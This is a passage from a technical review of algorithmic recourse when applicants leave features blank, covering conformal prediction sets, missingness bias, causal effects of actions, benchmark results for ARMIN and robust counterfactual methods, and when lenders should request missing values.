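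Coverage of the true value then carries over to recourse validity. Let X be the applicant's true record, and let a be an action that works for every record in S. Whenever X is in S, the action works for X. It can therefore fail only when X is outside S, so

P(h(X + a) = +1) ≥ P(X is in S) ≥ 0.95.

This holds for any classifier and any way of choosing a from the form and the set. It assumes that the lender finds an action for everyone. If the lender finds one for only some applicants, at most 5% of all applicants get advice that fails, but they can make up more than 5% of those who get advice.

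The argument for coverage depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration records and the new applicant's record, including the hidden income, are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition. Here, an applicant who leaves the income blank must resemble another random draw from the people who filled it in. Lee and colleagues note that the standard method is enough if values are missing completely at random.

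The 95% is also an average over people, so coverage could be 99% for homeowners and 85% for tenants. As with expected validity, people who already qualify count as successes. If only 40% of applicants would be rejected on complete data, advice could fail for up to 12.5% of those applicants.

When several features are missing, the set has to contain all their true values at once. If each of three features has its own 95% set, the guarantee that all three sets contain the true values drops to 85%. For a linear classifier, the lender can avoid this drop by predicting the total number of points that the missing features contribute and calibrating that one prediction.

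Most conformal research on missing values instead predicts an outcome, such as a diagnosis, for someone whose features are incomplete. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) argues on grounds of equity that patients with missing data shouldn't get intervals that are less likely to contain the true outcome. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) aims for the stated coverage within every pattern of missing features, whatever the reason they are missing. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that requiring this coverage for every pattern can make the prediction sets too wide to be informative.

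An applicant would want the same kind of guarantee, with 95% coverage among people who leave the same fields blank. But these methods can calibrate on incomplete records because the outcomes are known. When the target is the missing income, records that leave income blank can't be used for calibration, because the true income is unknown.

### A finite sample

ARMIN and the baseline RobustAR treat a list of sampled records as the set of possible records. The true record is almost never on the list. But if the classifier is linear and the true record comes from the same distribution as the samples, an action that works for all 100 sampled records fails for the true record only about 1% of the time.

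The sampled incomes come from a model such as MICE, so the 1% is right only if the model's distribution is right. The conformal method compares the model's predictions with real people's incomes and allows for the errors it finds.

### When people with low incomes don't answer

Both methods still learn from people who answered. Suppose 100 applicants have savings of 1 and their forms differ only in income. Their incomes are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 20 applicants at each level. The income field is blank for 17 of those who earn 2, 8 of those who earn 4, 3 of those who earn 6, and one each of those who earn 8 and 10. The 30 people who don't answer earn 3.4 on average, and the 70 who do earn 7.1.

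The lender sees only the 70 stated incomes. The table shows the advice it would give and how often that advice would work.

| Basis for the advice | Rise in savings | Works for those who answered | Works for those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the stated incomes | 0.44 | 54% | 7% |
| At least 75% of the stated incomes | 1 | 79% | 17% |
| At least 95% of the stated incomes | 2 | 96% | 43% |
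| Whole range from 2 to 12 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The 95% set's coverage guarantee holds for people who answered, but the set is needed for people who didn't. The whole-range advice avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common each income is. A set based on a strict rule, such as a legal minimum wage, is equally safe, but one based on what similar people reported is not.

Drawing a list of 100 incomes from the stated ones would work better than one might expect from the table. The list would include an income of 2 about 99% of the time, and requiring the action to work for every income on it would then give a rise of 3. This depends on the three people who earn 2 and stated their income. If they had left the field blank too, no sample of the stated incomes, however large, would include a 2.

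If high earners are the ones who don't answer, as in a simulation by Kanamori and colleagues, the error goes the other way. Reverse the numbers, so that 17 of the people who earn 10 leave the field blank, and so on down. The stated incomes now average 4.9, and advice based on that mean is to raise savings by 1.56. It works for 28 of the 30 people who didn't answer, but 25 of them already qualify and needn't save anything. The 95% set asks all 30 to save 3 more. The whole-range advice asks for the same amount, so it is immune to failure but not to excess. (For a feature that counts against the applicant, such as debt, the directions swap. Advice asks for too little when people with large debts hide them.)

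### How much selective withholding can a set tolerate?

If the gaps depend only on observed features such as age, the lender can correct for them by giving more weight to people in the calibration group who answered but resemble those who didn't. The right weight is proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that someone with a given form states their income.

Lee and colleagues prove that even then, when features are continuous, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible distribution while keeping the average size of its sets bounded. They instead group people with similar values of p and guarantee coverage within these groups. This guarantee holds if p is known exactly, as when researchers decide at random whom to ask. A bank would have to estimate p, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. *Conformalized matrix completion* (2023) has a similar result for intervals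 that predict the missing entries of a table. Their coverage declines gradually as the error in the estimated probabilities grows.

If the gaps depend on income itself, the correct weights depend on the missing incomes. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) deals with a similar problem in medicine, where doctors may have chosen who got a drug based on an unrecorded condition. It assumes a limit Γ on the strength of this hidden influence and builds sets that keep their coverage for any influence up to that limit.

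For the loan form, this would mean assuming that knowing an applicant's income changes the odds that they state it by a factor of at most Γ. By Bayes' rule, each income is then at most Γ times as common among people who don't answer as among those who do. With Γ = 1, income has no influence on whether applicants state it, given the rest of the form.

In the example, 3 of the 70 people who answered (4.3%) earn 2. Among those who didn't answer, the share could be as high as 4.3% × Γ. Once Γ exceeds about 1.17, this is more than 5%, so a 95% set has to include an income of 2, and the rise in savings goes from 2 to 3. The lender can't learn Γ from the data, but it can calculate the largest Γ at which its advice still has the promised coverage. Here that is about 1.17, which isn't much protection because the actual factor for people who earn 2 is about 13.

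### Blanks that don't hide a number

A field may also be blank because no number belongs there. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues give the example of income from employment for someone who isn't employed (*Learning What Not to Impute*, 2026). They propose a model that infers which blanks to fill and which to leave. But they point out that the two kinds look the same in the data, so telling them apart requires further assumptions.

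This can make even the whole-range requirement insufficient. If the lender counts "not employed" as an income of 0, savings must rise by 4, and advice based on a range from 2 to 12 fails. The set should include "not applicable" wherever that is a possible answer. Letting a model like Zhang and colleagues' remove possibilities from the set would be risky for recourse. The model uses high uncertainty about a value to identify meaningful blanks, but uncertainty is also high when an ordinary income is hard to predict, and the applicant needs protection against that uncertainty.

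### When the action changes a value that nobody recorded

So far, following the advice has left the missing value unchanged. Suppose instead that the rule is income + 2 × savings − debt ≥ 10, and an applicant with an income of 8 and savings of 2 leaves the debt blank. Debts on record run from 0 to 4. The lowest possible score is 8, so a new job that pays 2 more seems to be enough whatever the debt is. But the applicant has to borrow 1 to buy a car for the commute. If they owed 4 before, they now owe 5 and score 9, which is still below 10.

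The formula x + a ignores the car loan because it changes only the features that the advice mentions. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much this can matter even with a complete record. In its example, a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1, and a person has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. Earning 0.5 more would be enough if spending stayed the same. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the person needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more, which is 1 when α is 0.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

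The strict requirement can handle such effects on a missing feature if the set covers the values the feature could take *after* the action. If 4 is a legal ceiling on debt, the new job can't push anyone above it, and the original advice is still right. If 4 is only the largest debt on record, the set has to extend to 5, and the job must pay 3 more. A 95% prediction set is harder to adapt, because its coverage applies to debts at the time of the application. To calibrate it for later debts, the lender would need records of the same people before and after they acted, which Plečko and colleagues call recourse data.

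An action can also change observed features that the advice doesn't mention. If moving for the new job uses up some of the applicant's savings, knowing the current savings isn't enough. Causal recourse accounts for such changes with a structural causal model, in which each feature is a function of its direct causes and a background term for everything unrecorded. To predict an action's effect, one infers the person's background terms from their current features, sets the changed features to their new values, and recalculates the rest. If debt = β × income + u, for example, the current debt and income give u. When the debt is missing, each possible debt implies a different u.

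Even knowing every current value would not be enough to guarantee recourse. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an action affects other features, recourse can in general be guaranteed only when the true equations are known, regardless of the type or amount of data. Plečko and colleagues give an example in which a person has X = 0 and W = 0.5, and needs W ≥ 1. In one model, W = X + U. The other model is the same except that W = 1 − U when X = 1. Because U is equally likely to be positive or negative, both models predict the same data, even in a randomised experiment. But setting X to 1 raises this person's W to 1.5 in the first model and leaves it at 0.5 in the second.

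Karimi and colleagues therefore require only a high probability of success. They offer two methods, both of which assume that we know which features affect which. The first averages over many possible equations, assuming that the background terms are additive and normally distributed. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates the action's average effect on people who match the applicant on the features that the action can't affect. If one of those features is missing, the lender would also have to average over its possible values.

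Plečko and colleagues add that the background terms may change. In their example, a student fails an exam and is told to attend office hours before the resit. The student's ability stays the same, but sleep and stress may change. The student first scored 0, the pass mark is 1 and office hours add 1 point, so the student would just pass if nothing else changed. When sleep and stress vary as they normally do, the chance of passing is one half.

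"Every possible value" would then have to cover the values missing when the advice is given, the possible causal equations, and the background conditions when the person applies again. In the debt example, suppose each unit of extra income adds up to 0.5 to debt, and debt may also grow by up to 1 for other reasons. The raise r must then satisfy 0.5r ≥ 2 + 1, so the applicant needs to earn 6 more instead of 2.

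Each addition to the set can also leave more people without any advice. Li and colleagues tested this with a strict method on simulated loan applicants. When applicants couldn't raise their savings directly, the method found an action for 20% of them if the action had to work under four causal graphs, and for 1.9% if it had to work under eight. When applicants could raise their savings directly, the method found an action for more than 90% in both cases.

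The proof by Karimi and colleagues makes an exception for actions that affect no other feature. If extra savings leave income and everything else on the form unchanged, x + a is exact for the features the action could have affected, and the lender needs no causal equations to predict the action's effect. The lender does need to know that the savings have no such side effects, which would be false for an applicant who works fewer hours once they have money in the bank.

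## What do the experiments show about validity and cost?

Two groups have measured how often advice based on an incomplete record works on the complete one. Kanamori and colleagues tested their own method, ARMIN, which searches for the least-cost action that works for a share ρ of sampled imputations. In April 2026, Leofante and colleagues compared ARMIN with nine methods designed for complete inputs. Both groups deleted some values from complete records, used each method to generate advice from what remained, and applied that advice to the complete records.

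### ARMIN against two simpler methods

Kanamori and colleagues used five public datasets. Two of them, FICO (23 features) and GiveMeCredit (10), are about credit. The others cover employees who may quit (44), student performance (48) and wine quality (12). The classifiers were logistic regression, a neural network with 30 hidden units and a random forest of 50 trees. They deleted one, two or three values from each test record that the classifier rejected.

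The experiments compared ARMIN with two baselines. ImputationAR fills each gap with one estimate (the mean, k-nearest neighbours or chained equations) and finds the least-cost action for the completed input. RobustAR requires an action that works for all 100 sampled imputations, while ARMIN, with ρ = 0.75, allows the action to fail for up to 25 of them.

When values were deleted completely at random, ImputationAR's actions worked significantly less often than RobustAR's or ARMIN's. Both of those methods had consistently high success rates on all the datasets and classifiers, but RobustAR's actions always cost more on average than ARMIN's. The largest ratio Kanamori and colleagues state is for the wine quality dataset with logistic regression and two missing values, where RobustAR's average cost was 3.59 times ARMIN's.

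A ratio of that size is less surprising than it looks. Take the loan example, where the lender approves if income + 2 × savings ≥ 10 and the applicant has savings of 1. Suppose the imputed incomes follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The savings needed then depend on how many of the imputed incomes the advice has to cover:

| The action must work for | Rise in savings |
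|---|---|
| 50% of imputed incomes | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.25 |
| 75% | 1.67 |
| 90% | 2.28 |
| All of 100 draws (on average) | 3.51 |

Covering all 100 draws requires 2.1 times as much saving as covering 75 of them. The ratio would be 3.7 for an applicant whose average imputed score is already at the threshold. The percentile-based cost used in the experiments can widen the gap further. Most of RobustAR's extra cost therefore probably comes from a few extreme draws.

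ARMIN's main drawback is speed. For the neural network on FICO, it took 96 seconds per person on average, compared with 9 for RobustAR and 0.3 for ImputationAR. For the random forest, ARMIN took nearly four minutes and RobustAR 2.5 seconds. ARMIN has to work out which imputations to ignore, which makes the search much harder. How the time grows with the number of missing values is unclear, because the paper reports identical running times for one, two and three missing values, down to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

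### Choosing ρ on credit data

Kanamori and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 on GiveMeCredit, where the classifier predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. Success rate and cost both rose with ρ, but the success rate had almost levelled off by 0.6. For individual borrowers, the cost rose sharply once ρ passed about 0.9.

Cost rises because each further percentage point means covering a rarer and more unfavourable income, as the table above shows. It is harder to explain why the success rate levels off. If the sampled incomes had the same spread as the true ones, the rate should have kept rising with ρ. Perhaps a few very large incomes in the training data made the sampled incomes too spread out, so that covering 60% of them already covered nearly everyone's true income. Or the allowed changes may be so coarse that most actions overshoot. Either way, the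 0.6 figure comes from one dataset with one missing feature, and I would not expect it to carry over to others.

Kanamori and colleagues also show what each method advised one borrower whose monthly income they had deleted:

| Method | Advice | Cost | Works on the true record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cost action with income known | 3 fewer payments 90 days late | 3.00 | Yes |
| ImputationAR (mean) | Use 0.49 less of the credit limit | 2.75 | No |
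| RobustAR | Use 0.36 less of the credit limit, and 3 fewer payments 90 days late | 5.42 | Yes |
| ARMIN | 3 fewer payments 90 days late | 3.00 | Yes |

ARMIN found the best action without knowing the income, while RobustAR added a second change that this borrower didn't need, which raised the cost by 81%. The example favors ARMIN, as a paper's examples tend to favor its own method. The advice is also odd, because nobody can undo a late payment. The borrower would have to wait for three late payments to drop off the record, and a cost of 3.00 is a poor measure of how long that takes.

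### When the reason for the gap changes

The 2023 version of the paper gives exact figures for GiveMeCredit. Kanamori and colleagues ran two tests with a logistic regression classifier. They deleted the incomes of borrowers older than the median age in one test, and of borrowers who earned more than the median income in the other. The robust baseline was the predecessor of RobustAR, and CEPIA was the earlier method that offers a set of up to four actions.

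| Method | Older borrowers: works | Average cost | Higher earners: works | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 41% | 3.10 | 78% | 4.02 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 3.06 | 83% | 4.02 |
| Chained equations | 47% | 3.10 | 80% | 4.02 |
| Robust baseline | 100% | 4.00 | 100% | 4.90 |
| CEPIA | 100% | 3.50 | 100% | 4.10 |

Single imputation did far better when values were missing not at random, which is usually considered the harder case. This is because the imputers learned from borrowers at all income levels, so they tended to underestimate the incomes of people who earn more than the median, and most of the advice erred on the safe side. Neither version of the paper tests the more dangerous case, in which low earners withhold their incomes.

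CEPIA's 100% isn't comparable with the other rows because CEPIA counts as successful if any of its actions works. Its cost is that of the lowest-cost action that works, which assumes that borrowers choose correctly. No working action can cost less than the best one for the complete record, so CEPIA's cost shows that advice based on full information would cost at most 3.50 on average for the older borrowers and 4.10 for the higher earners. The robust baseline therefore cost at least 14% more than such advice for the older borrowers and at least 19% more for the higher earners.

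These percentages are probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how much the cost of recourse rises when it must be valid under every imputation. In this version, the baseline drew 100 incomes uniformly from the allowed range. With one missing feature and a linear classifier, the lowest of 100 such draws is usually very near the bottom of the range. The increase was modest here compared with the ratio of 3.59 on the wine data, though both figures depend on the dataset and the comparison method.

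The groups were small, and the reported percentages fit groups of at least 91 older borrowers and 133 higher earners. If an action works for all of 91 people, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. With a different cost measure, the robust baseline worked for 98.9% of the older borrowers, which fits one failure in 92.

### Ten methods on the same incomplete inputs

Leofante and colleagues tested whether methods that protect counterfactuals against changes in the model also protect them against imputation errors. They used four datasets with 4 to 11 continuous features: wine quality, diabetes, concrete strength and power plant output. For each dataset, they trained a two-layer neural network and picked 100 test inputs. They deleted one, two or three values from each input completely at random and filled the gaps with the mean, k-nearest neighbours or chained equations (MICE). Every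 method then had to move the input to the opposite of its true class. They ran ARMIN only with MICE, which it uses internally.

The table describes the ten methods and gives their recourse validity, which is the share of actions that worked on the true input. The results are for inputs with two missing values, imputed with MICE. Leofante and colleagues count the last five methods as robust.

| Method | Counterfactual it returns | Concrete | Power plant |
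|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | Closest point across the boundary, found by integer programming | 53% | 51% |
| Wachter | A close point across the boundary, found by gradient descent | 78% | 43% |
| BLS | Closest point in the target class on the line to a random training point of that class | 66% | 62% |
| KDTreeNNCE | Nearest training point in the target class | 68% | 53% |
| ARMIN | A point based on an action that works for several imputations | 79% | 75% |
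| MCER | Like MCE, but must keep its class under small changes to the model's weights | 64% | 53% |
| RNCE | Training point that keeps its class under such changes | 80% | 53% |
| PROPLACE | Close and realistic point that keeps its class under such changes | 85% | 54% |
| STCE | Point that keeps its class under changes typical of retraining | 93% | 63% |
| APAS | Point that keeps its class under a sample of plausible model changes | 86% | 60% |

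For every method except Wachter, the failures come entirely from the difference between the imputed input and the true one. Wachter's counterfactual reached the target class only 84.6% of the time on average, because gradient descent can get stuck. Wachter has the same problem with complete inputs. In *RecourseBench* (2026), a comparison of 27 recourse methods, it always succeeded on linear models but succeeded only 74% and 70% of the time in two tests with neural networks.

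### Why protection against retraining might help

Suppose the lender's weights of 1 for income and 2 for savings could each fall by 0.1 when it retrains its model. With an imputed income of 6, the applicant needs savings s such that

0.9 × 6 + 1.9 × s ≥ 10,

which gives s = 2.42, a rise of 1.42 instead of 1. Under the current model this leaves a margin of 0.84 points, so the advice works for anyone who earns at least 5.16. It still fails for the applicant who earns 4 and ends up with a score of 8.84. The size of the margin depends on how much the weights may change, not on how uncertain the income is.

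The overall results support the hypothesis. With one value missing, Leofante and colleagues found a median recourse validity of 0.856 for the robust methods and 0.713 for the others. With three missing, the medians were 0.703 and 0.589. A rank test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other, gave p-values of 0.00008 and 0.0026, respectively.

Those p-values are too low because the test treats every combination of method, dataset and imputer as an independent observation, even though the combinations reuse the same 100 inputs per dataset. Four datasets provide much less evidence than the number of scores suggests. The grouping is also rough, because it counts ARMIN as non-robust even though ARMIN is designed to withstand imputation errors. Including ARMIN raises the non-robust group's median.

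MCER is the robust version of MCE, and RNCE chooses among training points as KDTreeNNCE does, but adds a robustness requirement. On Concrete with MICE, the requirement raised validity from 53% with MCE to 64% with MCER, and from 68% with KDTreeNNCE to 80% with RNCE. On the power-plant data, the gains were 2 points and zero, respectively. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced RNCE, found it more robust to model changes than taking the nearest neighbour. That advantage seems to extend to missing values only where the imputation errors are fairly small.

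Tests with Wachter's settings also suggest that the margin is the cause. Recourse validity improved when Leofante and colleagues made the search continue further past the boundary before stopping. Larger search steps helped too, probably because the last step overshoots the boundary. But validity stayed at about 80% even when the search ignored cost altogether, so moving the counterfactual further past the boundary isn't always enough.

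### The imputer often mattered more than the method

With two values missing, every method did worse on the power-plant data than on Concrete, except that BLS did better when k-nearest neighbours filled the gaps. Leofante and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the characteristics of the data, but a simpler reason may be that the power-plant data have only four features, so deleting two removes half of each input and deleting three leaves a single observed value. The student data that Kanamori and colleagues used have 48 features, so deleting two removes only 4% of each input, and most deleted features probably have little effect on the decision. Counts of missing values therefore aren't comparable across datasets, and it would be more informative to report how much the missing features can change the score.

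The choice of imputer made a large difference on the power-plant data:

| Method | Mean | MICE | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCER | 26% | 53% | 61% |
| RNCE | 30% | 53% | 65% |
| PROPLACE | 31% | 54% | 66% |
| APAS | 35% | 60% | 71% |
| BLS | 33% | 62% | 82% |

Replacing mean imputation with k-nearest neighbours at least doubled validity for all five robust methods, but the methods differed by only 10 points when they all used MICE. The imputers ranked in the same order on Concrete, with smaller gaps. For example, the validity of APAS was 78% with mean imputation, 86% with MICE and 93% with k-nearest neighbours. This fits the earlier point that a more accurate imputer helps once the advice includes a margin.

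BLS has the highest figure in the table, 82%, even though it wasn't designed to be robust. It moves towards a random point in the target class, often changing many features at once, and it had the highest cost of any method on Concrete. Perhaps its figure is high because its search stops well past the boundary, but the results don't show whether this is the reason.

### How ARMIN did in someone else's test

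When all ten methods used MICE, ARMIN had the highest validity on the power-plant data, at 75%, followed by STCE at 63%. On Concrete, ARMIN's 79% was about level with RNCE but below STCE's 93%. Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so the standard error is 4 or 5 points. ARMIN's lead over STCE on the power-plant data could be due to chance, but its lead over MCE, which had 51% validity, is too large for that.

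Leofante and colleagues don't state which ρ they used. If it was 0.75, as in the original experiments, validity of 75% and 79% is about what we should expect from ARMIN when its sampled imputations are roughly right. In that case, a higher ρ might have closed the gap to STCE on Concrete, at a higher cost. The comparison uses only one setting of ARMIN, against methods that have other settings of their own.

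The cost results are harder to interpret. On Concrete with MICE, the average cost was 0.31 for ARMIN, 0.35 for MCE and 0.73 for STCE. STCE therefore had higher validity than MCE but about twice the cost, and Leofante and colleagues report that higher validity generally came with higher cost among the robust methods. But ARMIN's cost should not be lower than MCE's, because MCE minimises cost and only has to satisfy one imputation. The likely explanation is that this cost (criterion C3) includes imputation error as well as effort. The reported spread around ARMIN's cost is also only about a tenth of that for the other methods, so the spreads may not describe the same kind of variation. ARMIN's 0.31 is therefore not good evidence that its advice is easy to follow.

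ARMIN's clearest weakness was plausibility. Leofante and colleagues measured it with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. On their scale, a typical point scores about −1 and more unusual points score lower. ARMIN scored −1.40 on Concrete and −2.87 on the power-plant data, the lowest of all the methods, while methods that pick training points scored close to −1. Leofante and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy several imputations leads to unrealistic counterfactuals, and leave the details to future work.

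This may happen because ARMIN minimises cost and has no term that keeps the result realistic, so if it needs a larger margin, it changes the lowest-cost feature further. MCER, which also optimises for cost, scored −1.76 on the power-plant data. An operator may be given a combination of temperature and pressure that the plant never reaches. The classifier was also trained on few examples of such combinations, so its prediction that the output will meet the target is less reliable. Recourse validity doesn't capture this, because it depends only on the classifier's prediction.

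### Does cheap advice fail half the time?

MCE's advice stops closest to the decision boundary. Advice that stops exactly at the boundary should fail about half the time if imputation errors are balanced, and MCE's results with MICE, 53% on Concrete and 51% on the power-plant data, fit that prediction. The prediction is for linear classifiers, and these were neural networks. However, networks of this type are linear in small regions, so the argument should hold approximately when the imputation error is small.

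The observed 51% is only a rough confirmation because, with 100 inputs, it is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 61%. MCE also adds a small margin by default, which should raise its validity slightly.

Mean imputation did worse, with 44% on Concrete and 23% on the power-plant data. The assumption of balanced errors does not hold there. Replacing unusual values with averages pulls an input towards the middle of the data, so an input deep inside one class looks closer to the other class than it is, and the method recommends too small a change. The 41% for mean imputation on GiveMeCredit may have a similar cause, because a few very high earners raise the mean and most borrowers earn less than the value that replaces their income.

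### Deleted values and real gaps

The true values behind real gaps are usually unknown, so researchers have to delete known values themselves to check the advice. About 20% of the records in GiveMeCredit have no monthly income. These are the borrowers the method is meant to help, but nobody can tell whether its advice would work for them. Kanamori and colleagues tried CEPIA on a diabetes dataset with real gaps. For one patient without skin thickness and insulin measurements, it returned three actions that lowered blood glucose by 48 to 69 units, two of which also changed body mass index. They acknowledge that they can't tell which action is appropriate.

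Artificial deletion probably makes the task easier than it is in practice. Leofante and colleagues deleted values completely at random and only from the test inputs, so the classifier and the imputers could learn from complete training data. A bank whose past applications also have blank fields would have fewer complete examples to learn from, and those might be less representative. The main comparison by Kanamori and colleagues has the same limitation. Their two tests with other missingness mechanisms involve one dataset, one missing feature and a linear classifier.

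Neither study checked whether an action works for every possible value of the missing features. They counted an action as a success if it worked on the true record. For logistic regression, testing each action once, on the record with the least favourable values, would show how many of ARMIN's and RobustAR's actions already meet the strict requirement. Searching for an action on that same record would show how many people have no action that meets it, which neither study reports.

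## When is it better to ask for the missing value?

Every method so far is meant to give good advice without the missing value, but the lender could often ask for it. In the loan example, the lender approves if income + 2 × savings ≥ 10, and the applicant has savings of 1 and leaves the income blank. Raising savings by 3 works for every income from 2 to 12. If the lender learns the income first, it can advise the exact increase this applicant needs.

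### What the answer is worth

Suppose again that the income is equally likely to be 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9.

| True income | Rise needed once the lender knows it | Saved by answering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.9 |

On average, answering lowers the required savings by 1.9, or $19,000. Someone who can put aside $10,000 a year would get the loan almost two years sooner. Asking is better if the applicant would rather disclose their income than wait that much longer.

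In general, the value of asking about feature j is

c(a_strict) − E[c(a*(x_j))],

where a_strict is the cheapest action that is valid under every imputation, and a*(x_j) is the cheapest one that is valid once x_j is known. The saving can't be negative for any applicant, because a_strict also works at the true value, so the best advice for that value can't cost more.

Part of the 1.9 comes from protecting against an income of 2, which never occurs in this distribution. A rise of 2.5 is enough to cover the five incomes that do occur, and compared with that rise, the answer saves 1.4 on average. Compared with a rise of 2, which is ARMIN's advice at ρ = 0.75, the answer saves 0.9 on average and also prevents a failed application by anyone who earns 3.

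The lender has to estimate these savings from applicants who stated their income, and those applicants may differ from the ones who didn't. In the earlier group of 100 applicants, most of those who left the field blank were low earners. For the 70 who answered, knowing the income saves 2.3 on average compared with the strict advice. For the 30 who didn't, it would save only 0.67, because 17 of them earn 2 and need the full rise of 3 anyway. The lender would therefore overestimate how much asking helps the applicants who left the field blank.

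Asking for the exact income isn't always necessary. If the question is only whether it is at least $60,000, three of the five possible applicants say yes and need a rise of 1. The other two get the strict advice of 3, so the average is 1.8. The yes-or-no answer therefore lowers the average advised rise by 1.2, compared with 1.9 for the exact figure.

The conditional advice described earlier lets an applicant who earns 4 see that raising their savings by 2 is enough, without disclosing anything. But if they reapply with savings of 3 and leave their income blank, their score could be anything from 8 to 18, so a lender that wants to be certain has to ask for their income. If they reapply with savings of 4, the lender never has to ask. Never disclosing their income costs applicants the extra $19,000 on average.

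### Reasons not to ask

Kanamori and colleagues assume that people hide values on purpose, and they designed ARMIN so that it doesn't need to acquire them. European law gives some support to this design. Tran and Fioretto (2023) point out in *Data Minimization at Inference Time* that the EU's data protection regulation requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. They add that organisations spend a lot of effort checking the information people disclose, so unnecessary questions create work for the lender too.

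In medicine, asking for a missing value may mean ordering another test, and *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) notes that ordering every test for every patient may delay treatment. Some values can't be obtained at all, such as a power plant's humidity reading from a morning when the sensor had failed.

Applicants may also have a reason to leave their income blank, depending on how the lender treats missing values. If the lender decides using an imputed income of 6, everyone who earns less than 6 looks better with the field blank. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2, for example, gets the loan only by leaving the field blank. If the lender instead treats a blank as the lowest possible income, nobody gains by withholding theirs.

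### Questions that can't change the decision

Asking for a missing value is pointless if no answer would change the decision. Tran and Fioretto built a method that asks for sensitive features one at a time and stops once the remaining ones can't change the decision. They call the features disclosed by then a *pure core feature set*.

In their example, three features each lie between −1 and 1, and the lender approves if

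job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0.

The lender already knows the job score. If it is 1, the lowest possible total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the lender can approve the applicant without asking anything. If it is −0.9, the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1, so the lender asks for the location. If the location is 1, the highest possible total is −0.9, and the lender can reject the applicant without asking about income.

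For a linear classifier, the test only requires the highest and lowest possible scores. The lowest score comes from filling each gap with its least favourable value, as in the strict requirement for recourse. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the method stops. For neural networks, Tran and Fioretto have no efficient exact test, so they sample possible values and check that the prediction stays the same. This doesn't guarantee the same prediction for values outside the sample.

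With neural networks, people disclosed less than half of their sensitive features, and on some datasets 90% fewer, with little loss of accuracy. Linear classifiers lost no accuracy.

However, even when the missing income can't change the rejection, it can change the advice. Suppose the rejected applicant can improve only the job score. With a location of 1, they need a job score of at least 0.5 − 0.5 × income, which is 0 for the highest income and 1 for the lowest. The score must therefore rise by between 0.9 and 1.9, so the income can more than double the effort needed to reverse the rejection. For recourse, the lender should stop asking only when no answer could make the advice easier to follow by enough to justify the question.

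Stopping early also protects some people's privacy more than others'. In the running loan example, applicants with savings of 4 or more qualify without stating their income, while those with less have to state it or save more. Tran and Fioretto leave such unequal effects to future work.

### Which question to ask first

Choosing questions one at a time, with each choice depending on the answers so far, is called active feature acquisition. In the usual formulation, which Aronsson and colleagues set out, a system picks a feature, pays its cost, sees its value and then either picks another or stops and predicts. It tries to minimise

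E[prediction loss + λ × total cost of the features acquired],

where λ sets how much accuracy is worth. There may also be a fixed budget per person.

Finding the best sequence of questions is often computationally intractable, so many methods look only one step ahead and pick the feature that helps most on its own. These methods can overlook a useful feature. Aronsson and colleagues describe a case in which one feature indicates which of many others matters for a given person. Asking for it first avoids many questions, but if it doesn't help predict the outcome by itself, these methods would give it no value.

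The same idea applies to the effort of recourse. Suppose the rule is income + 2 × savings − debt ≥ 10 and the applicant leaves both income and debt blank. Debt lies between 0 and 6, so the strict advice is to raise savings by 6. If income has the five values above and debt is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 6, learning the income lowers the average increase needed to 4, and learning the debt lowers it to 4.5. If the applicant minds both questions equally, the lender should ask about income first.

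Most research in this area aims at prediction. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and Rezvan, 2025), the field's first benchmark, treats the problem as a trade-off between predictive performance and cost. In September 2026, Galwaduge and Samarabandu proposed explanation-driven feature acquisition (EDFA), which chooses features based on the recourse they make possible.

### How one answer can make another change useful

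EDFA relies on the *Markov blanket* of the outcome. In a causal graph, this consists of the outcome's direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children), and the other direct causes of those effects (its spouses). Once all of these are known, the remaining features add no information about the outcome.

A feature's spouse, meaning another cause of the same effect, can become informative about that feature once the effect is known. Suppose a borrower can miss a payment either because they are short of money or because they pay by hand and forget. Paying by hand may be unrelated to someone's finances in general. But once the lender sees a missed payment, knowing that the borrower pays by hand makes forgetfulness a more likely explanation and money trouble a less likely one.

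Galwaduge and Samarabandu prove a general version of this. If a spouse is linked to the outcome only through a shared child, changing the spouse can alter the prediction only after the system observes that child or something the child affects. The result assumes that the model uses only blanket features and makes the best possible predictions from them.

The method groups each parent or child with its spouses into a unit and then works as follows:

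1. Find the blanket and its units from the training data.
2. Start with the features that are free to obtain.
3. For each unit not yet started, add 1 to the number of spouses and divide by the cost of the parent or child. Pick the unit with the highest result and acquire its parent or child.
4. Complete that unit by acquiring its spouses, starting with the one that adds the most information about the outcome per unit of cost.
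5. After each acquisition, check which known features would now flip the prediction if changed. Continue until the budget runs out or the whole blanket is known.

A child that costs 2 and has three spouses scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so it comes before a child that costs 1 and has no spouses, which scores 1. In one of the credit examples, the system obtained the number of an applicant's accounts that had ever been at least 60 days late. Changing a value it already had, the number of accounts in good standing, could then flip the prediction, and the system advised raising that number from 39 to 42.

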